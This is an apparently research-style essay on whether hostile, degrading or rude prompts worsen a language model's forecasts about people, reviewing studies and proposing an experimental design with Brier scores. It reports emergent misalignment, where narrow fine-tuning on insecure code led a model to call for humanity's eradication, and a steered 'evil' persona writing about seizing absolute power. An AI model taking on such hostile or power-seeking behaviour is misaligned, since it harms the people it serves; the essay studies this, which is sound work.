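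The damage may come from the training examples rather than from warmth itself. If warm replies rarely contradict anyone, a model trained on them could learn to agree as well as to be kind. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) examined a related possibility with training conversations in which disagreeable users receive warm, calming replies. They were studying why warm training makes models easier to trick into harmful answers, a problem Ibrahim and colleagues did not find in their own models.

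### When narrow bad training spreads

Hostility can also emerge from training that has nothing to do with personality. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure computer code, and it began generating suggestions of violence and calls for the eradication of humanity. They had discovered emergent misalignment, in which the effects of narrow bad training spread to unrelated topics.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured how much else such training changes. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them on subjects outside the training data. For each kind of bad behavior, they calculated how far the model had moved from its original rate toward always behaving badly:

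> shift = (new rate − original rate) ÷ (1 − original rate)

For example, if a model's rate of false answers rises from 20% to 52%, its shift is 0.32 ÷ 0.8 = 0.4.

The models mostly kept their general ability. On tests of science knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, six of the eight models stayed within 1.7 points of their original average. The other two, Ministral 3 14B and Gemma 3 4B, lost 6.7 and 5.9 points.

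A model could keep most of its ability and still give more false answers. Llama 3.3 70B lost only 1.7 points on the ability tests, but it shifted toward false answers by 0.41. Its share of coherent replies also fell by 11 points, and Qwen3 8B's fell by 27. A hostile model might therefore make bad forecasts even when it still has the knowledge to make good ones.

The two newest models changed least. Gemma 4 31B had an average shift of 0.08, mostly from more deception, and Qwen3.8 27B hardly changed. Domingues and colleagues suggest that their training method may have reached less of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture, so its result isn't strong evidence that newer models resist bad training.

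None of these tests required a model to infer what someone believes or feels. They also can't isolate the effect of hostility, because many of the datasets use wrong answers, such as incorrect financial advice, as examples of bad behavior. A model trained on them may learn to be wrong as well as malicious. Domingues and colleagues found almost no misalignment in models trained on good answers to the same questions. This shows that the bad answers mattered, but not whether their malice or their falsehood caused the misalignment.

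### Would contempt for tenants spread?

Researchers disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread beyond the trained task, and how contempt would affect a model's forecasts depends on the answer. One explanation is that a model already contains something like an evil character, which bad training activates. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) defends a version of this account, in which training on insecure code pushes the model along an existing "evil" direction in its internal activity. If that is right, almost any malicious training could affect a forecast about the tenant.

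*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) disputes this. Li, Dai and colleagues found that misaligned models gave more evil answers to prompts that the original model had represented as similar to the training data. The correlation between distance from the training data and evil answers averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They found no general misalignment direction that worked across misaligned models, and argue that the effect differs fundamentally from a change of persona.

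If this second account is right, training on contemptuous messages about tenants should affect the tenant forecast much more than training on insecure code would. A test on unrelated questions could then miss damage to the forecast, which is what the company uses the model for.

### Steering along an "evil" direction

Some researchers have steered models along the "evil" direction, called a persona vector. They found it by comparing a model's internal activity during evil and good answers, much as Wu and Shi did for motives.

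Examples in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) show how steering can change what a model writes about people. One prompt read, "A person discovers a flaw in a system and thinks about the possible implications." In the steered model's continuation, the person seizes the chance to wreak havoc on the world and gain absolute power. An automated judge scored the text 90 out of 100 for evil and 88 for coherence.

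Nothing in the prompt suggested that the person was malicious. A model steered this way might similarly interpret a tenant's late reply as part of a scheme. But the model was continuing a story about an invented person, and it may have made the person a villain because that makes a better story. The example was also chosen for being both highly evil and highly coherent, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

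In *Persona Matters*, Wu and Henriksson (2026) steered three models toward traits such as evil, politeness or humor while the models wrote short answers to school questions. GPT-5.2 graded the answers from 0 to 1. Steering toward evil lowered gpt-oss-20b's average grade by 0.44. None of the traits had a statistically significant effect on Qwen3 32B's grades.

Steering Qwen3 4B toward humor did more damage than steering it toward evil or any other trait, lowering its grades by 0.42. Steering it toward being serious or factual also made its answers worse. As with personas in prompts, the disturbance caused by steering can matter more than the hostility of the trait. But *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that steering models along directions related to moral judgment lowered their MMLU scores by only 1 to 3 points.

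Steering changed Qwen3 4B's grades by an average of 0.26 on questions about literature and language, but only 0.07 on science questions. Working out why a tenant hasn't replied is more like interpreting a story than explaining a cell membrane, so predictions about people may be among the tasks that steering damages most.

Wu and Henriksson also had the steered models grade answers. Models steered toward evil graded more harshly, and those steered toward good graded more leniently. The change was similar for all kinds of simulated student, which looks like a shift in the grading threshold. But steering toward evil could also have made the models worse at telling strong answers from weak ones, which can't be detected from average grades alone.

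### Mental-state inference

The closest evidence on whether a callous model would get worse at inferring people's mental states comes from a study that tried to improve this ability. In *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, Chulo and Joshi (2025) steered Gemma 3 4B toward correct answers about what characters in short stories believe. In one story, a barista fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker secretly replaces it with almond milk. The model has to say which milk the barista thinks is in the pitcher.

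Steering raised accuracy from 32.5% to 46.7% on 1,000 such questions. Probes of the model's internal activity also showed that steering increased signs of processing emotion and reduced signs of analytical questioning. Chulo and Joshi conclude that a model's success at this task comes from emotional understanding. If they are right, training that suppressed a model's processing of emotion could also make it worse at working out what people believe.

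Their evidence is too weak for much confidence in that prediction. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%, and the steered model still scored below that. Without steering, it usually chose the milk that was really in the pitcher, and anything that disrupted this habit could have raised its score. Chulo and Joshi also didn't test whether blocking the emotional activity would remove the improvement, so the two changes may have occurred together without one causing the other.

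## Whether rude or threatening wording lowers a model's accuracy

A manager can also direct the hostility at the model itself. An insult like "Get it right this time, you worthless machine" gives the model no information about the tenant and no hostile character to play. If the forecast still gets worse, the insult probably disrupted the model's performance in general rather than lowering its view of the tenant.

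An experiment on dehumanizing language should also measure how much rudeness in general lowers accuracy. Suppose a model predicts 75% of tenants correctly under a neutral prompt and 70% when the prompt calls them freeloaders. If insulting the model also lowers accuracy to 70%, the slur did no more damage than other abuse, and the drop doesn't by itself show that the model understands tenants less well. Researchers have mostly tested rudeness on factual questions, but their results give some idea of how much disruption to expect.

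### A result that faded

The best-known finding is that rudeness improves accuracy. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) tested GPT-4o on 50 multiple-choice questions in subjects such as mathematics, history and science. They began each question with a phrase ranging from "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" to "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" Accuracy rose at every step from very polite to very rude, for a total gain of two questions out of 50.

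Three larger studies followed. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used the same kinds of phrases with three other models. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026), a follow-up with the same main title, added threats and flattery. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026) had the models write out their reasoning before answering.

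| Study | Questions | Models | Runs per tone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dobariya and Kumar, October 2025 | 50 | GPT-4o | 10 | Very rude 84.8%, neutral 82.2%, very polite 80.8% |
| Cai and colleagues, December 2025 | 1,446 | GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout | 10 | Very rude wording did worse in 27 of 36 comparisons and better in 5 |
| Dobariya and Kumar, May 2026 | 570 | GPT-4o, GPT-5-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash Lite | 10 | Threats changed accuracy by −11.1 to +1.3 points |
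| Kumar and Dobariya, July 2026 | 570 | The same four | 10 | Threats changed accuracy by −1.6 to +0.9 points |

The follow-up in May also tested GPT-4o on 50 questions, apparently the original ones. This time it scored 82.2% with very polite wording and 82.6% with very rude wording. Its lowest score was 80.4%, with the neutral prompt.

The December study made 36 comparisons, each between very rude wording and either neutral or very polite wording, for one model and one subject. Only three differences were statistically significant. In all three, which were in philosophy and law, accuracy was lower with very rude wording, by 1.9 to 3.2 points. Cai and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests, and 36 tests would produce about two significant results by chance alone.

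When subjects were pooled into sciences and humanities, very rude wording did worse in 11 of the 12 comparisons, by an average of 0.9 points across all 12. Three of the 12 were significant, a larger share than before pooling. This looks more like a small but real drop in accuracy, though the researchers conclude that the effect mostly disappears with pooling.

### Threats and flattery

The two 2026 studies drew their 570 questions from MMLU, ten from each of its 57 subjects. For each tone, the table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy from the neutral prompt.

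| Model | Very rude, May | Very rude, July | Threat, May | Threat, July | Flattery, May | Flattery, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.1 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +0.9 | −0.5 | +0.8 |
| GPT-5-nano | −4.4 | +0.6 | −11.1 | +0.5 | −4.3 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.6 | −2.4 | +1.3 | −1.6 | +0.4 | −0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | −3.9 | −2.3 | −6.7 | −1.2 | −10.4 | −1.4 |

Flattery lowered GPT-5-nano's accuracy in May about as much as insults did, and it lowered Flash Lite's accuracy more than threats did. One flattering prompt called the model the greatest of human inventions. If a model's accuracy drops 10 points after this prompt, the cause is probably the odd, emotional opening rather than hostility.

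In the July study, GPT-4o scored 89.0% with rude wording, 88.7% with threats and 87.8% with the neutral prompt. Both Gemini models did best with the neutral prompt. The study is sometimes summarized as showing that models score about 89% with rude and threatening prompts, but that is true only of GPT-4o.

The large drop in GPT-5-nano's accuracy under threats was gone by July, but the tests had also changed in several ways. The models now reasoned step by step, which may have protected them. One version of the threat in May was "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you," while the July threat was that the model's environment would be wiped if it chose the wrong option. The neutral prompt had also gained an opening phrase. For the Gemini models, Kumar and Dobariya also turned off hidden reasoning, which might explain why threats went from slightly helping Gemini 2.5 Flash to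 slightly hurting it.

### Why small tests disagree

Tone can greatly change a model's accuracy on a single question while barely changing its overall accuracy. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o each of 198 difficult science questions 100 times, opening with either "Please" or "I order you." Accuracy with one opening was 61 percentage points higher than with the other on one question, and 63 points lower on another. Across all the questions, these differences nearly canceled out.

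A short test contains only a few such questions, so its result depends on which ones happen to be in it. The July results for Flash Lite give a sense of scale. The rude prompt made the model miss 25 questions that it answered correctly under the neutral prompt. Its total fell by only 17, so it must also have gained 8. In all, 33 of the 570 answers, or 5.8%, changed between right and wrong. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, the typical gap between two tones would be:

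> typical chance gap = √(share of questions that change ÷ number of questions)

This is √(0.058 ÷ 50), or about 3.4 points, for 50 questions and about 1 point for 570. Luck would therefore produce a difference roughly as large as the original 4-point advantage for rudeness, in either direction. The 3-point loss for Flash Lite on 570 questions is harder to attribute to luck.

Repeating the same 50 questions ten times doesn't solve this problem, because repetition only addresses the error that arises because a model may answer the same question differently each time. In July, for example, GPT-4o did better on average with the rude prompt than with the neutral one, but worse in two of the ten runs. A researcher who had done only one of those two runs would have reported the opposite result. The first study's significance tests compared averages from its ten runs, so they suggest that the difference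 would recur on those questions, but not that it would appear on others. Flash Lite gave identical results in all ten runs, so the nine repeats added no information.

The same uncertainty affects older research. Dobariya and Kumar describe a 2024 study by Yin and colleagues in which the rudest prompts lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B. GPT-4 scored slightly higher with the rudest prompt (76.5%) than with the politest (75.8%). The rudest prompt called the model a scumbag, and this harsher wording may partly explain why later results conflict with these.

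### Shorter and longer answers

Rude wording also changes how much a model writes. Kumar and Dobariya counted output tokens, the words and word fragments that a model generates. GPT-4o wrote 17% less with the rude prompt than with the neutral one, while Flash Lite wrote 35% more. The largest difference was between the polite and neutral prompts. Flash Lite averaged 2,195 tokens with the polite prompt and 1,222 with the neutral one, or 44% fewer.

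Tone may not be the cause of any difference in accuracy, because the prompts also asked for different amounts of effort. The rude prompt told the model not to "give any extra text," and the polite one told it to evaluate the question carefully. The neutral prompt asked for a single letter, although the system prompt told every model to show its reasoning.

Less reasoning can produce mistakes. One question was how to aim a cannon on a moving truck so that the ball travels as far as possible. With the rude prompt, Flash Lite used 435 tokens and answered 45 degrees, the textbook rule for a stationary cannon. With the neutral prompt, it used 10,358 tokens and correctly answered 49 degrees. A forecast about a tenant could become less accurate in the same way if a manager's "just give me a number", even said politely, led the model to skip her record.

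Not every lost point was a real mistake, though. One business ethics question was missing the numbered statements that its answer choices referred to. With the rude prompt, Flash Lite replied that the answer could not be determined, which was marked wrong. With the neutral prompt, it made up plausible statements and happened to choose the right letter.

Longer reasoning doesn't guarantee a better answer either. *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (2026) tested how well models judged the relevance of texts to search queries. One reasoning model used 120% more reasoning tokens with rude prompts than with neutral ones, but its judgments agreed least with the reference judgments when the prompts were rude. The rude prompts also changed the instructions about how much to explain.

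For open-ended answers, researchers have measured quality instead of accuracy. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) rated five models' answers in English, Hindi and Spanish on features such as clarity and depth, which an answer can have even when its forecast is bad. Polite wording improved average quality by up to 11%, but assertive wording worked best in Spanish.

### When the model stops answering

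In the four accuracy studies, researchers used old or inexpensive models and insulted them once per question. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, tested eight more capable models in longer conversations. A user asked for something harmless, such as help with code or a plan, and became more abusive over five messages. The researchers ran 48 of these conversations with each model.

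By the fifth message, Gemini 3.1 Pro unconditionally refused to continue in 24 of the 48 conversations and GPT-5.6 Sol in 15. Four models never refused unconditionally, but some of them did little work. Claude Fable 5 always said it was still available, but its fifth reply contained work on a task in only 7 conversations. GPT-5.5 kept working in 38 conversations and Grok 4.5 in 44.

No model refused outright in the first three messages, so a single insult is unlikely to cause a refusal. But a manager who berates the assistant throughout a long conversation might get no forecast at all. Counting these refusals as errors could make a model look much worse at predicting people than it is. A model that refuses half the time but is right about 80% of tenants when it answers would score only 40%.

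The May study measured accuracy as the share of all questions answered correctly, so a refusal would have counted as an error. Dobariya and Kumar speculate that threats triggered GPT-5-nano's safety mechanisms, which could have caused some refusals, but they did not report how many replies contained no answer.

### Questions about people

One study of tone did include social judgment. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 14B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.2 by putting short emotional sentences before questions from six benchmarks. The sentences expressed anger, disgust, fear, sadness, happiness or surprise, and could be mildly rude to the model. One angry sentence read "I can't freaking believe we're even discussing this nonsense!"

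Accuracy usually changed very little. The changes varied most on SocialIQA, which asks about people's motives, feelings and likely next actions in everyday situations. No emotion consistently helped or hurt accuracy on these questions, and the same emotion could help one model and hurt another. Zhao and colleagues suggest that emotional wording affects answers more when the question already requires reasoning about people. If they are right, tests on factual questions understate how much an insult could affect a forecast about the tenant.

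SocialIQA's situations are invented, and its correct answers come from what other people consider likely, so it doesn't test predictions about real people. The emotional sentences also weren't always aimed at the model, so some might have changed how it interpreted the situation.

A comparison on arithmetic problems shows how easily the effect of ordinary rewording can be mistaken for an effect of emotion. Putting an angry sentence before the problem lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.8 points across four models. Rewriting the problem itself in an angry tone lowered it by 1.6 to 2.5 points, and rewriting it in a surprised tone lowered it by 6.6 to 7.8. Surprise isn't hostile, so the rewriting itself probably caused most of the drop. Zhao and colleagues didn't report results for a version rewritten without emotion, which would have tested this directly.

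MMLU is less useful here. It includes psychology, sociology and moral scenarios, but with ten questions per subject, one changed answer moves a subject's score by 10 points. In May, tone affected Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores most in law, logic, physics, economics and mathematics. The significant results in philosophy and law from December might mean that interpretive questions are more vulnerable to tone, much as steering changed one small model's grades more in literature than in science. But answering philosophy questions is a different task from predicting what someone will do, such as whether they will answer an email.

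Insults to a model could also change its threshold. In the relevance study, a DeepSeek model was too lenient with moderate wording. Both very rude and very polite wording made it stricter, which increased its agreement with the reference judgments. *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* suggests that this could explain why some researchers find that rudeness helps and others that it hurts, since becoming stricter improves a judge only if it was too lenient before. A model sorting tenants into evasive and honest might likewise label more of them evasive after being insulted, even if the prompt said nothing negative about the tenants.

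One rude sentence usually lowers a model's accuracy on factual questions by a few points at most, and sometimes not at all. If a slur lowers the accuracy of forecasts about tenants by 2 points, it could easily be causing the same general disruption that rude wording causes on factual questions.

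## How to test the effect

A research team could test the effect by asking a current model to predict the same people's behavior with differently framed prompts, then scoring the predictions against what those people did. A worse score under the hostile framing wouldn't be enough to show that hostility caused it, because a refusal, an unfamiliar role or an odd opening sentence can also lower the score. Most of the design below consists of comparisons that separate these causes.

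### Sixteen versions of one prompt

The team tests all 16 combinations of four roles for the model, two descriptions of the person and two instructions for answering. The facts about the tenant stay the same in all of them.

| Part of the prompt | Version | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Neutral | "You are a local landlord who rents to tenants." |
| | Warm | "You are a kind landlord who likes tenants." |
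| | Competitive | "You are a shrewd landlord who outbargains tenants." |
| | Hostile | "You are a ruthless landlord who despises tenants." |
| Description | Neutral | "The tenant is a cyclist who lives near a park." |
| | Degrading | "The tenant is a leech who lives like a pig." |
| Instruction | In character | "Answer as this landlord would." |
| | Best forecast | "Set the role aside and give your most accurate probability." |

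The test varies the role and the description separately because rivalry and contempt may have opposite effects. The two instructions go into separate conversations so that the first number can't influence the second. In-character answers will probably change more, since Sturgeon and colleagues found that role prompts alter a model's output far more than its internal representation of what is true.

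The team also needs a fifth role of about the same length, with details irrelevant to the task, such as "You are a left-handed landlord who collects stamps." *Principled Personas* (2025) reports that irrelevant details like a name or a favorite color significantly changed performance on 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model and the detail. If the stamp collector forecasts as badly as the ruthless landlord, hostility probably isn't the cause.

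No role should mention the behavior that the model has to predict. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) repeated classic psychology experiments on language models and told some of them that they were "comfortable disagreeing with others." One of the experiments measured how often the model disagreed with a group. Bose acknowledges that such results may only show a model following an instruction. The role of a landlord who "knows that tenants never answer" would create the same problem.

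The prompt shouldn't reveal the purpose of the test either. In the Asch conformity experiment, everyone else in a group gives an obviously wrong answer. When Bose presented this as a routine task, gpt-oss-120B never went along with the group, but it conformed 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the experiment. A model that recognizes a study of dehumanization might likewise produce the result described in its training data.

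### Outcomes the model can't remember

A model that has seen the outcomes during training can recall them instead of predicting, so the framing might seem harmless even if it makes predictions worse. Few researchers guard against this. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites a review of 53 studies, only one of which compared models' predictions with people's on new scenarios.

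Using data that became available after the model's training ended is one safeguard. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) tested a version of GPT-4 with a training cutoff of April 2023 on a household survey wave released in October 2024. Recording the forecasts before the outcomes exist is even safer. If a property company plans to send its payment offers next month, the team can collect every forecast this month, when no model can have seen the replies.

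The sample has to include people who really are hostile, because a suspicious prompt is most likely to improve predictions about them. In *Large Language Models Can Predict Human Strategic Decisions*, Gonzalez-Fernandez, Lu and Normann gave GPT-5 and paid human forecasters the same conversations between players of three economic games. GPT-5 predicted the players' next moves better than the human forecasters did, almost entirely because it was better at predicting cooperation. Both GPT-5 and the human forecasters had trouble predicting betrayal.

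An overall score can hide this weakness. *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used records of 42 Chinese students who each played a six-round game with five different chatbots and could talk before choosing whether to cooperate. Eight open models forecast each choice. When a student had announced a choice, showing the models the current round's conversation barely changed their accuracy, from 73% to 74%. But accuracy rose from 76% to 95% when the student kept to the announcement, and fell from 65% to 17% when the student broke it.

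Sorting people only by what they eventually did can mislead, because a prompt that made a model distrust every promise would improve its predictions for broken promises and worsen them for kept ones, even if the model learned nothing about who would break them. The team should also sort people by evidence collected before they decide and hidden from the model. In a game played for money, players could privately tell the researchers beforehand whether they plan to exploit their partner. Few tenants would admit to such a plan, so the team probably needs game players as well as tenants.

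Finally, every forecast about a person needs a matching forecast about something other than a person. Each prompt could contain two records, one for the tenant and one for a machine in her building, such as the boiler. Both versions would keep the same role and insult, and only the last question would change, from whether the tenant will reply within a week to whether the boiler will need a repair by spring. The boiler should be in a locked basement, so that calling the tenant a leech gives no information about its condition.

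### Checking the prompts before trusting the scores

The team needs manipulation checks to test whether the hostile framing affects the model's behavior, because a prompt that the model ignores can't show whether hostility matters. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) used two such checks. In the first, a model prompted to be extroverted averaged 5.00 out of 5 on a questionnaire's extroversion scale, compared with 1.27 for one prompted to be introverted. In the second, GPT-5 identified the intended personality in 47 of 50 conversations.

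The same prompts also changed the model's scores on other traits. A hostile prompt could similarly make a model less conscientious, which could lower its accuracy without changing how it represents the tenant. So the questionnaire should measure other traits as well as hostility.

A model can also pass one check and do less well on another. In the study by Sturgeon and colleagues, models given a role prompt always gave the character's identity when asked who they were, but a judge model rated their answers to broader questions only 59 out of 100 for being in character. For the degrading description, the team can ask the model separately how well the tenant can plan, whether she feels embarrassment and how kind she is. The first two answers show how human the model makes her out to be, and the third shows how likable.

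The measurements need checking too. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) compared two samples of answers from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference. Kaplan then trained models on medical advice with a growing share of harmful answers, to see how small a change the test could detect. To check a forecasting test in a similar way, the team could replace 5%, 10% or 20% of the tenants' records with strangers' records. If the test misses the resulting loss of accuracy, it would probably miss an equally large loss from hostility.

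Kaplan also found that reasoning can hide the effect of training on harmful advice. When one small model reasoned before answering, its answers were no different from those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when up to three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. The team should test each model with and without reasoning where it can, because an operator may turn reasoning down to save money.

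### Why one wording isn't enough

In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave personality questionnaires to 13 open models. They crossed five personas with five equivalent versions of each part of the prompt (the persona's wording, the task instruction, the question and the answer symbols). For many questions, these supposedly harmless changes explained more of the variation in answers than the choice of persona did. In most models, changing the instruction and the answer symbols mattered more than rewording the persona or the question.

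The largest of these models had 14 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may be less sensitive to format. But a team that tests one insult in one format could still easily mistake the effect of the format for the effect of the insult. The team should write at least ten versions of every role and description, and several ways of asking for the probability, and rotate them all across tenants.

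Each tenant counts as one unit in the statistics, however many paraphrases are used, because ten forecasts about one person still have only one outcome. Kaplan likewise treats a question and its six paraphrases as one unit.

The prompts should be about equally long, but the team shouldn't force the answers to be. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) found that personas made answers longer, and that some of the personas' effects shrank when it compared only answers of similar length. Because the persona caused the extra length, the paper treats length as part of how the persona works. If contempt makes a model write less about the tenant and forecast worse as a result, correcting for length would hide that damage.

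### The loss on people and the loss on boilers

The formula for the Brier score is:

> Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the tenant replies and 0 if she doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if she replies and 0.64 if she doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Exaggerating makes the score worse on average. If the real chance is 60%, a forecaster who says 60% can expect a score of 0.24, while one who says 80% can expect 0.28.

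Suppose the team gets these scores with the best-forecast instruction:

| | Neutral framing | Hostile framing | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.180 | 0.205 | 0.025 |
| Boilers | 0.150 | 0.160 | 0.010 |
| Loss specific to people | | | 0.015 |

The last number is a difference in differences:

> specific loss = (0.205 − 0.180) − (0.160 − 0.150) = 0.015

The hostile framing made forecasts worse in general, but it affected forecasts about people more. Without the boiler forecasts for comparison, the team would have attributed the whole 0.025 difference to a poorer understanding of tenants.

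This subtraction assumes that general disruption would worsen both kinds of forecast equally. This is doubtful because the boilers were easier to predict to begin with, and distraction may worsen forecasts more on hard questions than on easy ones. A pilot study can help the team pick non-social questions on which the model scores about 0.180 under the neutral framing. Using several kinds of machine also makes the result less likely to depend on a peculiarity of boilers.

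It also helps to know how accurate the forecasts could have been. They can be compared with those of a simple statistical model fitted to other tenants' records, or of a specialized model such as Chiron. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, trained Chiron on data that included 1.4 million decisions, and it predicted individuals' behavior up to 28.4% more accurately than leading general models. If the model being tested is barely more accurate under the neutral framing than always predicting the average reply rate, there is little accuracy for the hostile framing to reduce, and a small loss would reveal little about the framing's effect.

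### A rule for refusals

Hostile prompts may make a model refuse to answer, and the team has to decide in advance how to count refusals. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, gave missing or invalid forecasts the worst possible loss of 1 in some of their main comparisons. Turtel and colleagues imposed the same penalty when they trained models with the Brier score. That discourages models from dodging hard questions, but here it could create the whole effect. Suppose the hostile framing changes none of the forecasts but makes the model refuse 3% of the time:

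> 0.97 × 0.180 + 0.03 × 1 ≈ 0.205

This is the same score as in the table, although the model understands tenants as well as before.

Bose recorded refusals as a separate outcome because they can remove more answers from one condition than from another. In one of Bose's experiments, adding any personality, agreeable or disagreeable, sharply reduced refusals. The team's main analysis should therefore include only tenants for whom the model answered under both framings, and list the refusal rates next to the scores.

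Leaving out refusals could still bias the comparison if the model refuses mainly on the hardest cases. A second analysis can replace each refusal with the average reply rate, which is roughly what a manager would assume without a forecast. If the two analyses give different results, the team shouldn't claim a clear loss of predictive ability.

### How many people the test needs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to compare two models. It works equally well for two prompts:

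> items needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the paired differences ÷ (loss to detect)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real loss of the chosen size. A paired difference is one tenant's score under the hostile framing minus the same tenant's score under the neutral framing. Pairing removes much of the variation caused by some tenants being harder to predict than others.

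If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.15, their variance is 0.0225. Detecting a loss of 0.025 on people then takes:

> 7.84 × 0.0225 ÷ 0.025² ≈ 282 people

The specific loss needs far more data because it is smaller and contains the random error from both sets of forecasts. If these errors are independent, the variance doubles to 0.045:

> 7.84 × 0.045 ÷ 0.015² = 1,568 people and 1,568 boilers

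A study with 282 of each could reliably detect a specific loss of about 0.035 or more. It would probably miss the 0.015 loss in the example, and a reader might then wrongly conclude that hostility has no specific effect. With 1,568 of each, an estimate of zero would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.0105, small enough to rule out a loss of 0.015.

The standard deviation of 0.15 is only a guess and should be replaced with an estimate from a pilot study. If hostile framing lowered the tenants' forecasts from 80% to 60% and from 40% to 20%, the standard deviation would be about 0.18, and detecting the 0.025 loss would take about 400 people instead of 282.

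Asking about each tenant several times helps up to a point. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points, but further repetition adds little.

Related items also provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the usual estimate. Results for tenants in one building may also be related, because the tenants share a manager and perhaps a boiler. If this tripled the standard error, the team would need about nine times as many people for the same precision. It should spread the sample over many buildings and treat each building as a group in the analysis.

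Splitting the sample also reduces precision. If half of the 1,568 people are hostile, each group of 784 is large enough to detect a loss of 0.015 within that group. But comparing the two groups can reliably detect only a difference of about 0.021 or more.

There are 20 prompts, including the stamp collector. Running each prompt four times on all 3,136 items takes 250,880 requests per model. The team can save money by running only the main comparisons on everyone and the rest on a random subset. It should name the main comparisons in advance, since 20 prompts allow so many comparisons that some will look significant by chance. *evalci* (2026) describes standalone Python functions that correct for multiple comparisons, analyze paired differences, account for related items and calculate sample sizes.

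### Finding the kind of error

A higher Brier score shows that the forecasts got worse but not how. Take the two equal groups of tenants again, with reply rates of 80% and 40%. Lower forecasts, identical forecasts and random noise can all raise the score from 0.20 to 0.24:

| Effect of the framing | Forecasts for the two groups | Brier score | After recalibration | After averaging many runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
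| None | 80% and 40% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Lowers every forecast by 20 points | 60% and 20% | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Gives everyone the same forecast | 60% and 60% | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Adds or subtracts 20 points at random | 100% or 60%, and 60% or 20% | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The quickest check is the signed lean, which is the average forecast minus the share of people who replied. It is −20 points in the second row and zero in the others. The team should calculate it separately for cooperative and hostile people, because opposite errors can cancel. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the overall lean was −0.1 points, but the models overestimated students' cooperation with an extroverted chatbot by 8.6 points and underestimated it with an agreeable one by 6.0. Neither error was significant after correction.

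Recalibration then shows whether the forecasts still contain useful information. It replaces each forecast with the share of people who replied after similar forecasts. In the second row, 60% becomes 80% and 20% becomes 40%, which restores the original score. A restored score means that the model could still tell the groups apart and the framing had only made its percentages inaccurate.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives a formula that explains why this works:

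> Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each forecast and the reply rate among people given that forecast. Resolution is the variance of the recalibrated forecasts, which measures how well they separate people who are likely to reply from people who aren't. Uncertainty depends only on the overall reply rate, which is 60% here, so it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The score is miscalibration minus resolution plus uncertainty. Lowering every forecast by 20 points gives 0.04 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.24, and giving everyone 60% gives 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Recalibration removes miscalibration but can't increase resolution.

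A forecaster who gives everyone 60% is perfectly calibrated, so a calibration chart would show nothing wrong. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) makes the general point that calibration curves can't reveal information a forecaster has thrown away.

With real data, forecasts take many values and the team has to fit a curve. A common choice, called Platt scaling, works with the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds:

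> corrected log-odds = a + b × original log-odds

In the second row of the table, a = 0.98 and b = 1 undo the damage exactly. The team should fit a and b on one half of the tenants and score the corrected forecasts on the other half, since a curve fitted and scored on the same people will look more accurate than it is. It also has to recalibrate the neutral forecasts in the same way, or it would be comparing recalibrated hostile forecasts with raw neutral ones.

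A correction taken from other research can make forecasts less accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tried a fixed value of b, about 1.73, to correct models' tendency to give probabilities too close to 50%. The Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

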